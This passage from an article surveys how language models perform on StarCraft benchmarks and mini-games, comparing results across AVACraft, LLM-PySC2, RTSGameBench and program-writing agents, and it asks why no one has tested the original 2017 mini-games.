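The difference between the full matches and the battles makes sense. In a match, ordinary code places the buildings and carries out general orders such as "attack", so a good economic plan can win. In a battle, JEV has to choose an action for every unit, and nothing stops several units from wasting their shots on the same dying enemy. GPT-6 wrote one plan per map and used it for all three battles there, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would fight if it could respond to events during a battle.

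Comparing these battles with AVACraft's suggests that the set-up matters a lot. GPT-4o won 81 per cent of its AVACraft battles on 3m, while the newer pair won none of its three. Every vision-language model in AVACraft failed on 2c_vs_64zg, which the paper calls a "true capability ceiling". The newer pair won one of its three battles there, and an older model, GLM-4-Plus, had already won one of 20 in LLM-PySC2.

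Slow answers matter much less if the model writes a program to play for it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents access to StarCraft II and an empty file. The agents experimented for as long as they liked, and the finished program played without a model's help. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play against the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat. They won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 test matches each. Three more programs, written for the strongest cheating opponent, won 16, 5 and 12. All matches were on maps the agents hadn't seen during development.

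Beating built-in opponents is a weak test, however. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models one hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's programs were the best overall, but they won only 7 per cent of their matches against three of the strongest programs written by people.

Models that play the original StarCraft directly, without pausing it, look much weaker. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches between language models and judged that none played above beginner level. The ten top-ranked systems managed between 8 and 26 actions a minute, far fewer than the 180 or so that DeepMind allowed its mini-game agents. OpenAI's coding tool often split the work among separate agents for the economy, production and the army. These agents shared so little information that the army agent kept sending new units into battle one at a time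 while the others were planning a larger force. Dividing control among agents therefore still causes some of the problems it caused for GPT-4o-mini.

### What the new scenarios keep and what they correct

Like the 2017 mini-games, the newer scenarios are short, have a clear goal and focus on part of the game. Most of their opponents still follow scripts.

These scenarios also fix several weaknesses of the original mini-games. RTSGameBench and LLM-PySC2 have difficulty levels, so a model that masters a task can move on to a harder version. Human players of RTSGameBench used the same interface as the models and played ten games per setting, whereas DeepMind's Grandmaster may have played some mini-games only once. Kim and colleagues checked what their mini-games test by asking people to rate the skills each one requires. The intended skill got the highest rating for every mini-game, though other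 skills were also involved.

RTSGameBench can also produce new mini-games. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and a team of language models designs, codes and tests it. With a steady supply of new scenarios, researchers could check whether a model has a general skill or has only learned one map, which they can't do with the seven fixed mini-games.

Scores have become harder to interpret. In 2017, DeepMind's agents had the same interface and about the same rate of action on every map, so a score mostly reflected the network and its training. A language model's score also depends on how often it may act, whether the game waits for its response, and how much of the fighting ordinary code handles for it.

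### The original seven are still untested

Nobody seems to have published a test of a language model on the original mini-games, and cost doesn't explain why. GPT-4o cost $0.027 per decision in AVACraft. At that rate, a two-minute mini-game with 240 decisions would cost about $6.50, and BuildMarines, with 1,800 decisions, about $49. Most of the software also exists. The mini-games use Terran units, and LLM-PySC2 supported only Protoss at first, but Hong and colleagues extended it to all three races for HLSMAC.

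A language model would probably find some of the seven mini-games much easier than the first agents did. If the text gives the beacon's coordinates, MoveToBeacon takes one obvious order at a time. On BuildMarines and CollectMineralsAndGas, the model would already know what to build. DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings would be harder, because the model would have to carry out the right tactic in time as well as know it.
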